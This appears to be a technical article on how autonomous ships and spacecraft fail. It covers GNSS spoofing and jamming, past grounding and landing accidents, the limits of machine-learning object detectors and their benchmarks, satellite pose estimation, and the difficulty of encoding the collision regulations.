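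The figure of 970 ships a day can't refer to ships passing through the strait. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that takes security reports from merchant ships, lists only 1,450 full transits in both directions between 28 February and 6 August. Some ships crossed with their transmitters off, but far too few to explain the difference. The witness's number must include ships elsewhere in the Gulf, many of them probably at anchor. UKMTO also says that interference reports in August were below their March peak, and that missiles and drones were by then the greater concern.

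A more basic problem with using such counts to judge risk is that they measure only how often satellite positioning fails visibly. Analysts mostly find interference through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver. Interference stands out when the broadcast position is absurd, such as at an airport or inside a nuclear power plant. In March, Schuler (2026) reported a subtler pattern in *Electronic Fog of War*, in which false positions off the United Arab Emirates formed straight lines towards the strait. A slow drift like the one in the worked example might not appear in the counts at all, although it is the type most likely to get past a gate. The number of ships misled without anyone noticing is therefore unknown.

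### Two accidents in 2025

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on 10 May 2025, the day after the Red Sea reports. Windward, a tracking company, considered spoofing the likely cause (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Pole Star Global, another tracking company, reached a similar conclusion, which *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) presents as confirmation. Pole Star's analyst called the interference "jamming" but described fake signals, which is spoofing. Neither company was the official investigator, and Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the shipping line had not publicly confirmed the cause.

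There is strong evidence that the ship's broadcast positions were false. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the ship's track, including one to a place about 80 kilometres inland. The jumps are weaker evidence of why the ship ran aground, because no officer would steer by a position that far inland and a plausibility gate would have rejected it. If spoofing caused the grounding, the crew must have either followed a less obvious false position or lost track of the true one and failed to recover it by radar or by eye. AIS data can't show which instruments the officers were using. The companies' explanation is plausible, given the timing, but an inquiry would need the bridge recordings to confirm it or rule it out.

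The evidence for interference is weaker in the collision of the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, which caught fire on 17 June 2025 about 24 nautical miles off the Emirati coast. Observers suspected interference because it had surged in the area during the fighting between Israel and Iran. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry instead blamed a "navigational misjudgment by one of the vessels", according to Arab News' *Ship collision off UAE coast due to navigational misjudgment* (2025). The ministry was working from preliminary information and, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*, drew no link to interference.

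Frontline, which owns *Front Eagle*, told Lloyd's List that the collision was a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, and the security firm Ambrey also said it was not security-related, as DW reported. Shipping Australia (2025) describes a technical investigation then under way. "Misjudgment" could describe an error by an officer confused by false positions, but nothing the ministry published supports that reading. A list of casualties of GNSS interference should include *MSC Antonia* as suspected and omit this collision unless new evidence appears.

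### Spacecraft that miscalculated their position

Space accidents offer better evidence, because the craft transmitted data until close to the end and the operators published their findings. In three of them, the software detected a serious disagreement between its estimate and a sensor, but responded wrongly, in a different way each time.

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, passed over the rim of a crater with a cliff about three kilometres high during its descent on 26 April 2023 (Japanese time). The altitude measured by its rangefinder rose sharply, and correctly, because the ground below was now much lower. According to ispace (2023), the software classified the discrepancy between the measured and estimated altitudes as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The lander slowed to less than one metre a second, as planned, but it was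 still about five kilometres up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued to descend slowly until its fuel ran out, and then fell.

The engineers had added the gate as a precaution against a faulty rangefinder. They had originally planned to land on a flat plain, where a jump of three kilometres would have meant a fault. ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain on the new approach. Changing the site made a reasonable safety limit dangerous, and a change of that kind should reopen an approval.

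Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute inflated, the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a warning flag. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) explains that the software assumed the craft was turning at the sensor's maximum rate for as long as the flag stayed up. The designers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. An assumed rate of 150 degrees a second adds about two degrees of error in 15 milliseconds and 150 degrees in a full second. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

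Its radar was working normally. To convert the radar's distance into an altitude, the software had to allow for the lander's tilt:

altitude = measured distance × cosine of the tilt

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4,000 metres along the lander's axis would become an altitude of about minus 3,900 metres. The software detected that the radar and the estimate disagreed, but after five seconds it accepted the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without it. They had considered that the radar might be faulty, but not that the attitude estimate might be wrong. Because the calculated altitude was negative, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of about 30, and shut them off about 3.7 kilometres above the ground. Schiaparelli hit the surface at about 540 kilometres an hour, according to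 ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

DART, a NASA craft launched in April 2005 and unrelated to the later asteroid mission of that name, was meant to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM on its own and could not receive commands from the ground. When its estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. But NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* reports that this receiver's velocity readings were off by about 0.6 metres a second. Uncorrected, that error adds up to 108 metres in three minutes. Each new estimate soon went wrong too, and the software reset itself about once every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

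The developers had lowered the gain late in the project without proper testing, so the filter gave too little weight to new measurements. When investigators reran the pre-flight test data with the original gain, the cycle of resets stopped. A lower gain helped to expose a false signal in the ship example but prevented recovery from a bad starting point on DART, so no single gain is safe in both situations.

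The repeated errors made the thrusters fire too often, which wasted fuel. They also made DART miss the point where it was supposed to start measuring its distance to the satellite. The software would start that measurement only if DART came within 6.3 metres of the point, and DART passed less than two metres outside that limit. It could still measure the satellite's direction, so it steered accurately towards the satellite while its estimate of the distance was wrong. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, its software estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that the gap was widening.

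Schiaparelli's investigators recommended checks that would reject a negative altitude, or a change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within one second. Such checks are sensible, but a check on sudden changes led to the loss of Hakuto-R. Rejecting physically impossible readings is safer than rejecting unexpected ones. A lander can't be below the ground, and a radar that receives echoes from the surface can't be pointing at the sky. A three-kilometre jump in altitude is unusual, but a lander flying over a three-kilometre cliff should measure one.

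Software also needs a way to revise an estimate when later evidence contradicts it. Hakuto-R kept descending past its scheduled landing time without touching the surface, which was good evidence that its altitude estimate was wrong. A more robust design might have kept a second estimate that included the rejected readings, and compared both with what happened next. The Schiaparelli board thought the data aboard could have supported a safe landing even after the attitude error, if the designers had prepared a backup mode.

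In two lunar landings in 2025, the altitude sensor itself performed poorly. Intuitive Machines cited noisy laser altimeter readings as one reason its IM-2 lander ended up on its side in March. ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed that June after its laser rangefinder was late in producing valid measurements and the craft failed to slow down enough. A gate may correctly reject bad readings from such a sensor, but the lander still needs another source of altitude data.

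### Why the same problems arise with machine learning

These were mostly failures of conventional software. Investigators traced the Hakuto-R, Schiaparelli and DART failures to ordinary code, settings and design assumptions, and the two shipping accidents involved crewed vessels. These cases do not show that machine learning makes position errors more common, but there are good reasons to expect learned systems to be vulnerable to the same errors.

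A learned component often takes the state estimate as an input. If a neural network chooses a ship's route around traffic, a false position doesn't alter the radar's measurement of the distance to another vessel, so the ship may continue to avoid traffic competently. But the false position puts every charted rock in the wrong place relative to the ship, so the network could perform exactly as it did in testing and still choose a path across a shoal.

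Developers can also train a network to combine the sensor readings in place of the filter. If a false satellite signal drifts exactly as a current would, and no other sensor contradicts it, a network with the same information has no more basis than a Kalman filter for telling spoofing from a current. Training on normal voyages, where satellite fixes are nearly always right, could make matters worse because the network would probably learn to give those fixes a lot of weight. A network trained on examples of spoofing might detect subtle signs in the raw signal that a simple gate ignores, though an attacker could then change the method.

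A further reason is that all three spacecraft passed simulations that left out the condition that later mattered. ispace's simulations did not include enough of the terrain, Schiaparelli's left out part of the parachute's motion, and DART's assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. Engineers who train a network in a simulator build the simulator's omissions into the network, and may then test it in the same simulator. A network's faults would also be harder to trace afterwards. DART's investigators could change one number, the gain, and see the problem disappear, but a trained network has no single equivalent number.

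### Remedies

The best protection against a false position is a second source that doesn't depend on satellites. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told the industry in October 2026 to plan for GPS disruption and practise the alternatives. The alternatives PortNews lists are radar, visual and celestial navigation, and dead reckoning, which means working out a position from the last known one using speed, heading and time.

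Near a coast, radar is probably the most useful check. Suppose software compares the satellite position with the radar distance to a charted headland, and raises an alarm when they differ by 150 metres. If the headland lies in the direction of the false drift, the one-metre-a-second drift from the worked example would trigger the alarm in about two and a half minutes, long before the error could reach 1,800 metres. A single distance would not reveal a drift at right angles to it, so the software should use two or more landmarks in different directions. The depth sounder can also help check the position where the seabed has a distinctive slope. Neither instrument helps much far from land, but there are fewer hazards there.

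Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Radio jamming does not affect them, but their small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared produces a position error of 45 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the time. Better instruments drift more slowly but cost more. Inertial sensors can therefore track a ship's position through a short satellite outage. They can also expose spoofing, but only if the software keeps an inertial estimate that satellite fixes do not correct. Many systems continuously use those fixes to remove inertial drift, so a false signal that shifts the position gradually would shift the inertial estimate too.

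Celestial fixes are immune to radio interference, and their errors don't build up over time. A navigator with a sextant can usually find a position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel. Cloud or fog makes a fix impossible. Spacecraft routinely use star cameras to measure their orientation, but these don't measure altitude. Some landers also match camera images of the ground to a stored map to find their position.

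Better receivers can make interference less likely to succeed. Controlled reception pattern antennas, which combine several antenna elements, can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. Receivers that use several frequencies are also harder to jam than those that rely on a single GPS frequency. Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* describes this reliance on a single frequency as a weakness in certified aircraft equipment. On 20 October 2026, the Japanese classification society ClassNK extended its guidelines to ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew. An officer who receives a warning knows to stop using the satellite position, but then needs another way to determine the ship's position.

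Signal authentication addresses spoofing more directly. Europe's Galileo satellites add a cryptographic signature to their navigation data, which a suitable receiver can verify. A spoofer who invents the data can't produce a valid signature. Authentication does nothing against jamming, and someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a short delay may still deceive a receiver, because the signature is still valid when the signal arrives late. But authentication would turn many spoofing attacks into an obvious loss of signal, which is much easier to plan for than an undetected false position. Owners should therefore want it, but not as a substitute for radar or inertial checks.

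### How one cause can defeat several safeguards

DART's collision avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it failed to prevent the collision because it took its position and speed from the same faulty navigation data as the guidance system. The designers had not considered that those data might be so inaccurate.

A shared cause of failure can remove much of the benefit of a second position check. As a rough example, suppose that two checks each miss a dangerous error once in 100 occasions. If their failures are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each check's misses come from one cause that disables both, the joint failure rate rises to about one in 900. Adding a third check with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

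Ships have many such shared causes of failure. A single satellite receiver may feed the electronic chart, the autopilot, the AIS transmitter and the display in a remote operations centre. One jammer can block separate GPS and Galileo receivers because the two systems share a frequency band. Backups can also take over with so little warning that nobody notices. This happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its GPS antenna came loose and its position system switched to dead reckoning.

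With two independent sources, software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source to reject. The Schiaparelli Mars lander crashed after its designers settled that question in advance by assuming that one source was sound. A third independent source allows a majority vote, but if two of the three use satellites, a spoofer can mislead both and control the result.

Interference can also affect hundreds of craft at once, which a risk assessment that considers one craft at a time will miss. Turning offshore on a preset heading, for example, may be a safe fallback for one ship surrounded by normal traffic, but it is less clearly safe when every ship in a crowded strait loses its position in the same minute and AIS broadcasts become unreliable too. Satellites are also exposed, since many use GPS to find their own orbits and jamming from the ground can reach low Earth orbit.

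A shipowner can find many hidden dependencies on satellite positioning by disconnecting the antenna in open water, with a crew ready to take over, and recording every display and alarm that changes. This tests the response to a lost signal but not to a false one. To test for spoofing, engineers can feed a slowly drifting signal into the receiver and measure how far the estimated position moves before any independent instrument reveals the error. Sending the signal through a cable avoids interfering with other ships.

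## When the system fails to recognise what is in front of it

A ship with a position fix accurate to the metre can still hit a fishing boat, because no chart shows where the boat is. The software has to detect traffic, debris and people in the water as they come into view.

### How a learned detector finds objects

To train a detector, developers collect thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around every ship or buoy. The network predicts where the boxes belong, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called *weights*, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can draw boxes on new images. It gives each box a class, such as "vessel", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many designs produce several overlapping boxes for one ship, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others. In a crowded anchorage, that step can also delete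 the box for a second ship lying partly behind the first.

The system normally uses only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. Engineers measure the result with two ratios:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all objects present

Suppose 100 boats are present and a detector reports 120, of which 90 are real. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. With a lower detection threshold, it usually finds more boats but also mistakes more wave crests for boats.

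Researchers often combine the two ratios into *average precision*, which averages precision over the whole range of recall. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual version of the score averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. The score can be low because of missed boats, false alarms or badly fitting boxes, so it is not the percentage of boats found.

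The same methods work on thermal images, which show heat instead of visible light. Ship radar mostly uses conventional software to detect and track echoes, but researchers are adding machine-learning components. New Atlas' *AI co-pilot uses machine learning to reduce deadly sea collisions* describes SMART-SEA, a Texas A&M University project that works from raw radar data and uses machine learning to classify stationary hazards. The article gives no accuracy figures.

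Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the sensors that a ship can combine:

| Sensor | Main strength | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Fine detail and colour | Darkness, haze, rain, snow, glare |
| Thermal camera | Works at night | Heavy rain, warm backgrounds |
| S-band radar | Long range in bad weather | Sea clutter, rain; resolves distance only to 10–30 metres |
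| X-band radar | Finer resolution, 1–15 metres | Sea clutter, rain, snow |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Precise shapes at short range | Rain, snow, haze, reflections from the water |
| AIS | Identity, course and speed | Radio interference, false signals, ships that switch it off |

The rule for combining sensors matters as much as the choice of sensors. If the system raises an alert whenever any sensor detects something, recall goes up and precision goes down. If it requires two sensors to agree, the reverse happens.

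### The objects that detectors are most likely to miss

The first difficulty is that distant objects occupy few pixels. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about a metre at one nautical mile, so a five-metre boat seen from the side is about five pixels wide. On a thermal camera with 640 pixels across the same view, the boat is one or two pixels wide. A swimmer's head would be at least eight pixels wide in the visible image only within about 50 metres, a distance a ship at 18 knots travels in under six seconds. A longer lens enlarges the object but narrows the view.

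Small wooden and inflatable boats also reflect radar weakly, often carry no AIS transmitter and sit low enough for waves to hide them. A person in the water has all these disadvantages and can't move out of the way.

Fog reduces contrast. Liu and colleagues give the standard model:

observed brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the haze

Here t is the fraction of light that gets through. If a boat is 50 brightness levels darker than the sea and t is 0.1, the difference shrinks to five levels. Software can multiply the contrast by ten to restore it, but this also multiplies the camera's noise by ten.

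Sunlight reflected off the water when the sun is low can drive a strip of pixels to their maximum value, and no later processing can recover a boat inside that strip. Spray on the lens can blur the same part of every image until someone cleans the lens. At night, an ordinary camera may not show an unlit barge at all. A thermal camera shows an object only if it is warmer or colder than the water behind it, and a container that has drifted for days may be the same temperature as the water.

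A false alarm usually distracts the officer or causes an unnecessary turn, although frequent false alarms can lead a crew to ignore the system. If a camera misses a large ship, the error is often recoverable because radar and AIS will probably show the ship. A small wooden boat may not appear on any other instrument, so the camera's recall for such boats matters more than its recall for all traffic.

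### Why more looks may not help

A ship at 18 knots covers a nautical mile in 200 seconds. If its navigation system can first detect a stationary boat at that distance, the ship has 200 seconds to detect the boat, choose a manoeuvre and complete it. Suppose the system looks every 20 seconds, starting at that distance, and has a 10% chance of missing the boat each time. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The fifth look comes after 80 seconds, which leaves two minutes to turn.

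Now suppose that 5% of boats are invisible to the detector on every look, perhaps because its training images contained nothing similar. The chance of missing a boat on all five looks becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or just over 5%. This is about 5,000 times higher than 0.00001, and extra looks will barely reduce it.

A test on single images would not reveal the problem. If 5% of boats are invisible to the detector and each look misses a tenth of the rest, a single look misses 14.5% of all boats. An engineer who assumed that misses were independent between looks would calculate that five looks miss about 1 boat in 16,000, when the true rate is 1 in 20. Testers have to follow the same boats through whole approaches and record which ones the detector never finds.

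Misses in practice are probably somewhere between these two cases. A boat in the sun's reflection may stay there for a minute, so 30 video frames a second give the system far fewer than 30 independent chances to detect it.

Measures against false alarms can also make misses more likely. If the system reports a boat only after detecting it in three looks out of five, rather than one, the chance of missing it rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 120, even if misses are independent. But if wave crests trigger a false detection on 5% of looks, the same rule cuts the chance of a false alarm over five looks from 23% to about 0.1%.

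### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Public benchmarks let researchers compare detectors on the same images. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports five contests held between December 2025 and March 2026. The organisers came from companies and universities, so the contests were not wholly independent of industry.

In the thermal contest, 63% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median buoy or other navigational object measured about 8 by 19 pixels. The winner's average precision was 0.49, compared with 0.31 for the organisers' baseline. The winner's score rose to 0.83 when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by only half, so much of the shortfall came from badly fitting boxes. Every method did worse on navigational objects than on vessels, and small objects remained the main difficulty.

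The winning entry combined six models and took about 100 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, according to its team's measurements. In the 200-second example, it could process two images. The baseline processed about 32 images a second. A shipowner comparing accuracy figures should therefore ask whether they were measured on the version that will run aboard.

Another contest required software to find buoys in an image and match them to a chart. The winner had 92% precision and 69% recall, so it missed nearly a third of the buoys. The runner-up had 86% precision but found 76% of the buoys. It came second because the ranking also rewarded drawing tight boxes around the buoys, which matters less for navigation than detecting them.

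A third contest scored how well software could outline everything visible from a small uncrewed boat. The winner scored 95.8 out of 100 for water, sky and fixed obstacles but 37.7 for boats, buoys, swimmers and other moving or floating objects. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous.

In *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on a much larger collection of about 100,000 images from the waters around Zhoushan in China. The best model had an average precision of 88.4% for large ships and 56.7% for small ones. It scored 65.5% in rain, 71.9% in normal conditions and 72.9% in fog. Every model scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, although Liang and colleagues describe fog as degrading them all.

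The way they built the collection probably explains this. They removed severely blurred images and images without ships, and the annotators could label only what they could see. A boat completely hidden by fog was not labelled, so missing it did not lower the detector's score. Such scores measure how well software finds ships that a person can find in the same picture, not what proportion of the boats in a fog bank it would detect.

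Liang and colleagues also labelled every vessel "ship", partly because they consider vessel type unimportant for avoiding collisions. That view is debatable, since the COLREGs treat sailing and fishing vessels differently from ordinary power-driven ships.

The best model's average precision dropped from 71.8% on the Zhoushan images to 46.3% on a mixture of images from three collections. Some of that mixture also came from Zhoushan, so the drop on entirely unfamiliar images may well have been larger. A company that buys a system trained in one sea should expect it to be less accurate in another until tests there show otherwise.

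### The Lloyd's Register trial

Lloyd's Register's trial of Orca AI's system covered 828 nautical miles on a working ship, making it more realistic than tests on image collections. The ship passed through the Strait of Messina, port approaches, an anchorage and open water. Han Beng Koe, a ship performance specialist at Lloyd's Register, was the onboard assessor, and the Lloyd's Register human-factors team took part in workshops on how well the system supported its users.

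Lloyd's Register measured accuracy by precision and recall, but Computer Weekly does not report the scores or who paid for the trial. Orca AI's co-founder cites the number of vessels using the system as evidence that it detects objects earlier and more accurately, but sales figures can't establish that. The trial's precision and recall scores might establish it if someone published them with the number of objects, the distances and the weather.

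Even then, the choice of reference would affect the result. If Lloyd's Register's navigation references were mainly radar and AIS, the comparison would omit a wooden boat that neither instrument detected. The assessors might count a false alarm if the cameras found the boat, and might not notice the error if the cameras missed it too. This matters because Orca AI designed the system partly to find close-range objects that traditional instruments can miss. To measure recall for such objects, testers could place small boats and floating dummies at recorded positions, then approach them by day, at night and into the sun.

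### Matching the ground to a map

Spacecraft face a narrower recognition problem when landing, because mission teams can study the ground beforehand. Perseverance used *terrain-relative navigation*, which matches camera images to a stored map. When matching began during the descent, the estimated position could have been wrong by about three kilometres. The software matched a few large patches of ground for a rough fit, then many smaller ones, and could reduce the error to about 40 metres in roughly ten seconds. It then chose a safe landing point within reach, using a hazard map that engineers had prepared on Earth.

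NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe used a similar method to collect a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020. The team had planned to guide the probe by laser ranging, but Bennu's boulders left only small clear areas, so they instead gave the software three-dimensional models of selected surface features. The software predicted how each feature should look from the expected position in the current sunlight, then searched the camera image for a match. If the predicted contact point had been in a hazardous area, the probe would have backed away on its own. It touched down within about a metre of its target.

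Neither craft used a learned detector for this task. Engineers could therefore list what might make the matching fail, such as too few distinctive features or unexpected shadows. They could also check matches against each other, since many landmarks have to agree on one position. A system that has to recognise any boat in any weather has no comparable check. But terrain matching works only where someone has already mapped the ground in detail.

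### Estimating another spacecraft's pose

A spacecraft sent to refuel a satellite or remove it from orbit must determine the satellite's *pose*, its relative position and orientation. A dead satellite sends no signals and may have no markers to guide the approaching spacecraft. Many researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate pose from a single camera, which is lighter and uses less power than lidar. In one common method, a detector finds the satellite and crops the image around it. A second network marks known points, such as corners and antenna tips, and a geometric solver calculates the pose that would put those points where they appear in the image.

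Training a network requires images with known poses, and close approaches in orbit are too rare to supply them, so developers use computer graphics. Park and D'Amico (2024) explain in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* that real images have more noise and harsher light than rendered ones. Cameras and satellites also deteriorate in space in ways that are hard to simulate. A network can learn features that exist only in the graphics and then do badly on photographs. Researchers call this form of the simulation-to-reality gap the *domain gap*.

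Most of the 48 teams in the first pose competition did worse on real photographs of a model satellite than on rendered images, according to *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019). ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) describes the second competition, which concentrated on this gap and used a dataset called SPEED+. Teams received labelled synthetic images of the Tango satellite and had to estimate its pose in laboratory photographs of a model. The organisers took 6,740 of the photographs under diffuse light (the "lightbox" set) and 2,791 under a lamp that imitated direct sunlight ("sunlamp").

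In the dataset creators' own tests, one network's average orientation error was 1.5 degrees on synthetic images, 35 degrees on lightbox photographs and 48 degrees on sunlamp photographs. Another network's error was 45 to 81 degrees after synthetic training but only about six degrees after training directly on laboratory photographs, so the photographs themselves were not the problem.

The competition score is the orientation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of the distance, so lower is better. A score of 0.05 means an orientation error of no more than about three degrees. *DOPER* (2026) compares a recent network, also called DOPER, with the competition's leading entries and with EagerNet, which won a follow-up contest.

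| Method | Use of the laboratory photographs in training | Lightbox score | Sunlamp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPER, before adaptation | None | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| TangoUnchained, lightbox winner | Used without pose labels | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| lava1302, sunlamp winner | Used without pose labels | 0.165 | 0.059 |
| EagerNet | None, but some training distortions imitated them | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| DOPER, after adaptation | Used without pose labels | 0.047 | 0.058 |

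Most of the low scores that make the gap look nearly closed depended on help that a real mission would lack. The winners and DOPER trained on the organisers' test photographs, though without the correct poses, and the rules allowed this. Park and D'Amico object that a mission has no such images of its target until it arrives. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) adds that some leading teams used prior knowledge of the hidden test conditions, which the organisers later criticised. The winner of the maritime thermal contest also trained on the contest's unlabelled test images.

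Park and D'Amico's own network, SPNv3, is more relevant to a mission because they trained it only on synthetic images. They report that a medium-sized version would have won the lightbox category while taking no more than 40 milliseconds per image on a small computer similar to those flown on satellites. But they compared design options by their accuracy on the laboratory photographs, so the test images indirectly influenced the result. The model satellite in those photographs also has different surfaces from the real one.

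Tracking the target over several images can reduce the remaining error. In one laboratory sequence, DOPER's average orientation error was 7.2 degrees when it treated each image separately, and under one degree when a type of Kalman filter combined them. As with repeated looks at a boat, this works best for errors that vary from image to image. If the network consistently mistakes one side of a satellite for the other, the filter may settle on the wrong pose while its estimated uncertainty shrinks.

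Park and D'Amico have also proposed retraining the network in orbit, treating the filter's estimates as the correct answers. This could close the gap that laboratory tests leave, but the filter must first have converged on the right pose, or the network would learn its error.

### Radiation damage to a network's weights

Radiation can also change a network after launch by flipping the bits that store its weights. How much a weight changes depends on which bit flips. Many compact networks store each weight as an eight-bit whole number between −128 and 127. If a weight is 5, flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4, which hardly matters, but flipping its highest bit changes it to −123.

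Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, assume a rate of one bit flip per 100,000 bits per day for a type of unprotected memory in a 550-kilometre orbit. At that rate, the largest networks they consider, at 512 kilobytes (about 4.2 million bits), would have about 42 flips a day, or nearly three per orbit. Most would probably have little effect, but they would accumulate until something repaired them.

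Barma and colleagues warn that damaged weights could produce answers that are confident and consistently wrong. This is plausible, but their system exists only in simulation and they do not measure how often it would happen. The rate also varies widely with the orbit, the chip and its shielding.

A standard defence is to run three copies of a computation and take a majority vote. Barma and colleagues point out that voting fails if all three copies read the same damaged weights, because they will all produce the same wrong answer. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair single flipped bits, deals with the cause more directly. The software can also compare the weights with a checksum and reload them from a protected copy. These checks don't require judging whether the network's answers look reasonable, so engineers can test them thoroughly before launch.

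### Why confidence scores can mislead

Under the MASS Code, a system should detect when it has left its operational design domain. A learned detector's confidence score may not reveal this, because it mostly reflects how strongly an input favours one known answer over another. For example, a network with two classes, vessel and buoy, calculates a raw score for each and uses a standard formula to convert them into shares that add up to one. Raw scores of 4 and 1 give 95% for "vessel". If an unfamiliar object, such as a floating tree, doubles both scores, the result is 99.8%. Many detectors score each class separately and can give an unfamiliar object low scores for all of them, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

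Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the detections are correct, so that 90% of detections scoring 0.9 are right. Developers can calibrate the scores on test images, but the adjustment may not hold in different conditions. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2019 in which uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the data became less like the training data. They work for a company whose product relies on independent checks, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is sound because a network's confidence comes from the same weights as its answer and can share the same blind spots.

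Out-of-distribution detectors check for unfamiliar inputs more directly. Some measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. Others compare several networks, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and treat disagreement as a warning. These methods can work well when the whole image changes, as with dense fog, a dirty lens or a failing camera. They are much less likely to flag an unusual boat that occupies five pixels of an otherwise ordinary seascape. If the object detector also misses the boat, it draws no box around it and so produces no confidence score to check.

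False warnings are also a problem. If one image in 1,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of those but also 2% of ordinary images, only about one warning in 23 is genuine. Engineers can reduce false warnings by requiring several flagged images in a row, but this delays the response.

A ship can also check its detector by continuously measuring recall on objects whose positions are already known. If AIS and radar show ten ships within two miles and the cameras find only six, something is wrong with the view or the detector, whatever the confidence scores are. Where there is little traffic, charted buoys can be used instead. This check needs no model of what unfamiliar images look like, and it would expose a gradual loss of performance from salt on the lens. But nearly all of the known objects are large or well marked, so a good result gives little assurance that the system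 would detect an unlit wooden boat.

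## When the system chooses the wrong manoeuvre

Navigation software can turn a ship the wrong way even when it has the ship's exact position and has detected every vessel nearby. Whether a turn is safe depends partly on what the other vessel does next, and whoever is steering that vessel can't be sure what the first ship will do either. The collision regulations (COLREG) exist to make the two sides' expectations match.

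### The duties in the collision regulations

COLREG sets some duties for every vessel and others that depend on how two vessels meet. The table summarises the main duties in the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972), based on the consolidated text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legislation site.

| Rule | Duty | Difficulty for software |
|---|---|---|
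| 5, lookout | Watch by sight, hearing and all other available means | It needs microphones for fog signals as well as cameras and radar |
| 6, safe speed | Go slowly enough to avoid a collision and to stop in an appropriate distance | It must allow for small boats that its own radar may miss |
| 13, overtaking | A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (its sideways direction) keeps clear | An error of a degree or two can turn overtaking into crossing |
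| 14, head-on | Both vessels turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side | "Nearly reciprocal" courses have no stated limit in degrees |
| 15 and 16, crossing | The vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way, early and substantially | It must agree with the other vessel about which of them this is |
| 17, stand-on | The other vessel keeps its course and speed, may act if the first does not, and must act when the first can no longer prevent a collision alone | It must judge what the other vessel is about to do |
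| 2, departure | Break the rules if this is necessary to avoid immediate danger | Nobody can list the exceptions in advance |

The head-on and crossing rules apply between power-driven vessels, which must also keep clear of sailing boats, vessels engaged in fishing and vessels that can't manoeuvre normally.

Standing on is awkward for a machine because it means holding course and speed for a while despite a known risk of collision. Software that minimised the risk at every moment would turn the ship at once. The officer on the other ship, who was about to give way, might then turn into the first ship's new path.

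The head-on, crossing and overtaking rules apply only to vessels "in sight of one another", meaning that one can be observed visually from the other. In fog, when a vessel has been detected by radar alone, neither ship has the right to stand on, and both should take avoiding action in ample time. COLREG doesn't specify whether detection by a thermal camera that penetrates thin fog counts as visual observation. If a ship's software counts it, the ship may hold its course as the stand-on vessel while the officer on the other ship, who has only a radar echo, expects it to take avoiding action.

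### Terms that resist coding

Programmers can express parts of COLREG as calculations. Under Rule 7, for example, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change". Software can measure the bearing every few seconds and project how close the two vessels will come, although someone still has to decide how large a change counts as appreciable.

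"Ample time" is harder to define because it depends on the ships and the place. A small ferry can stop in a distance that would be far too short for a loaded tanker, and either ship needs more time if a third vessel blocks the obvious turn. If a developer requires action "at least 12 minutes before the closest approach", a ship cannot comply at a harbour entrance when another vessel appears from behind a headland with five minutes to spare.

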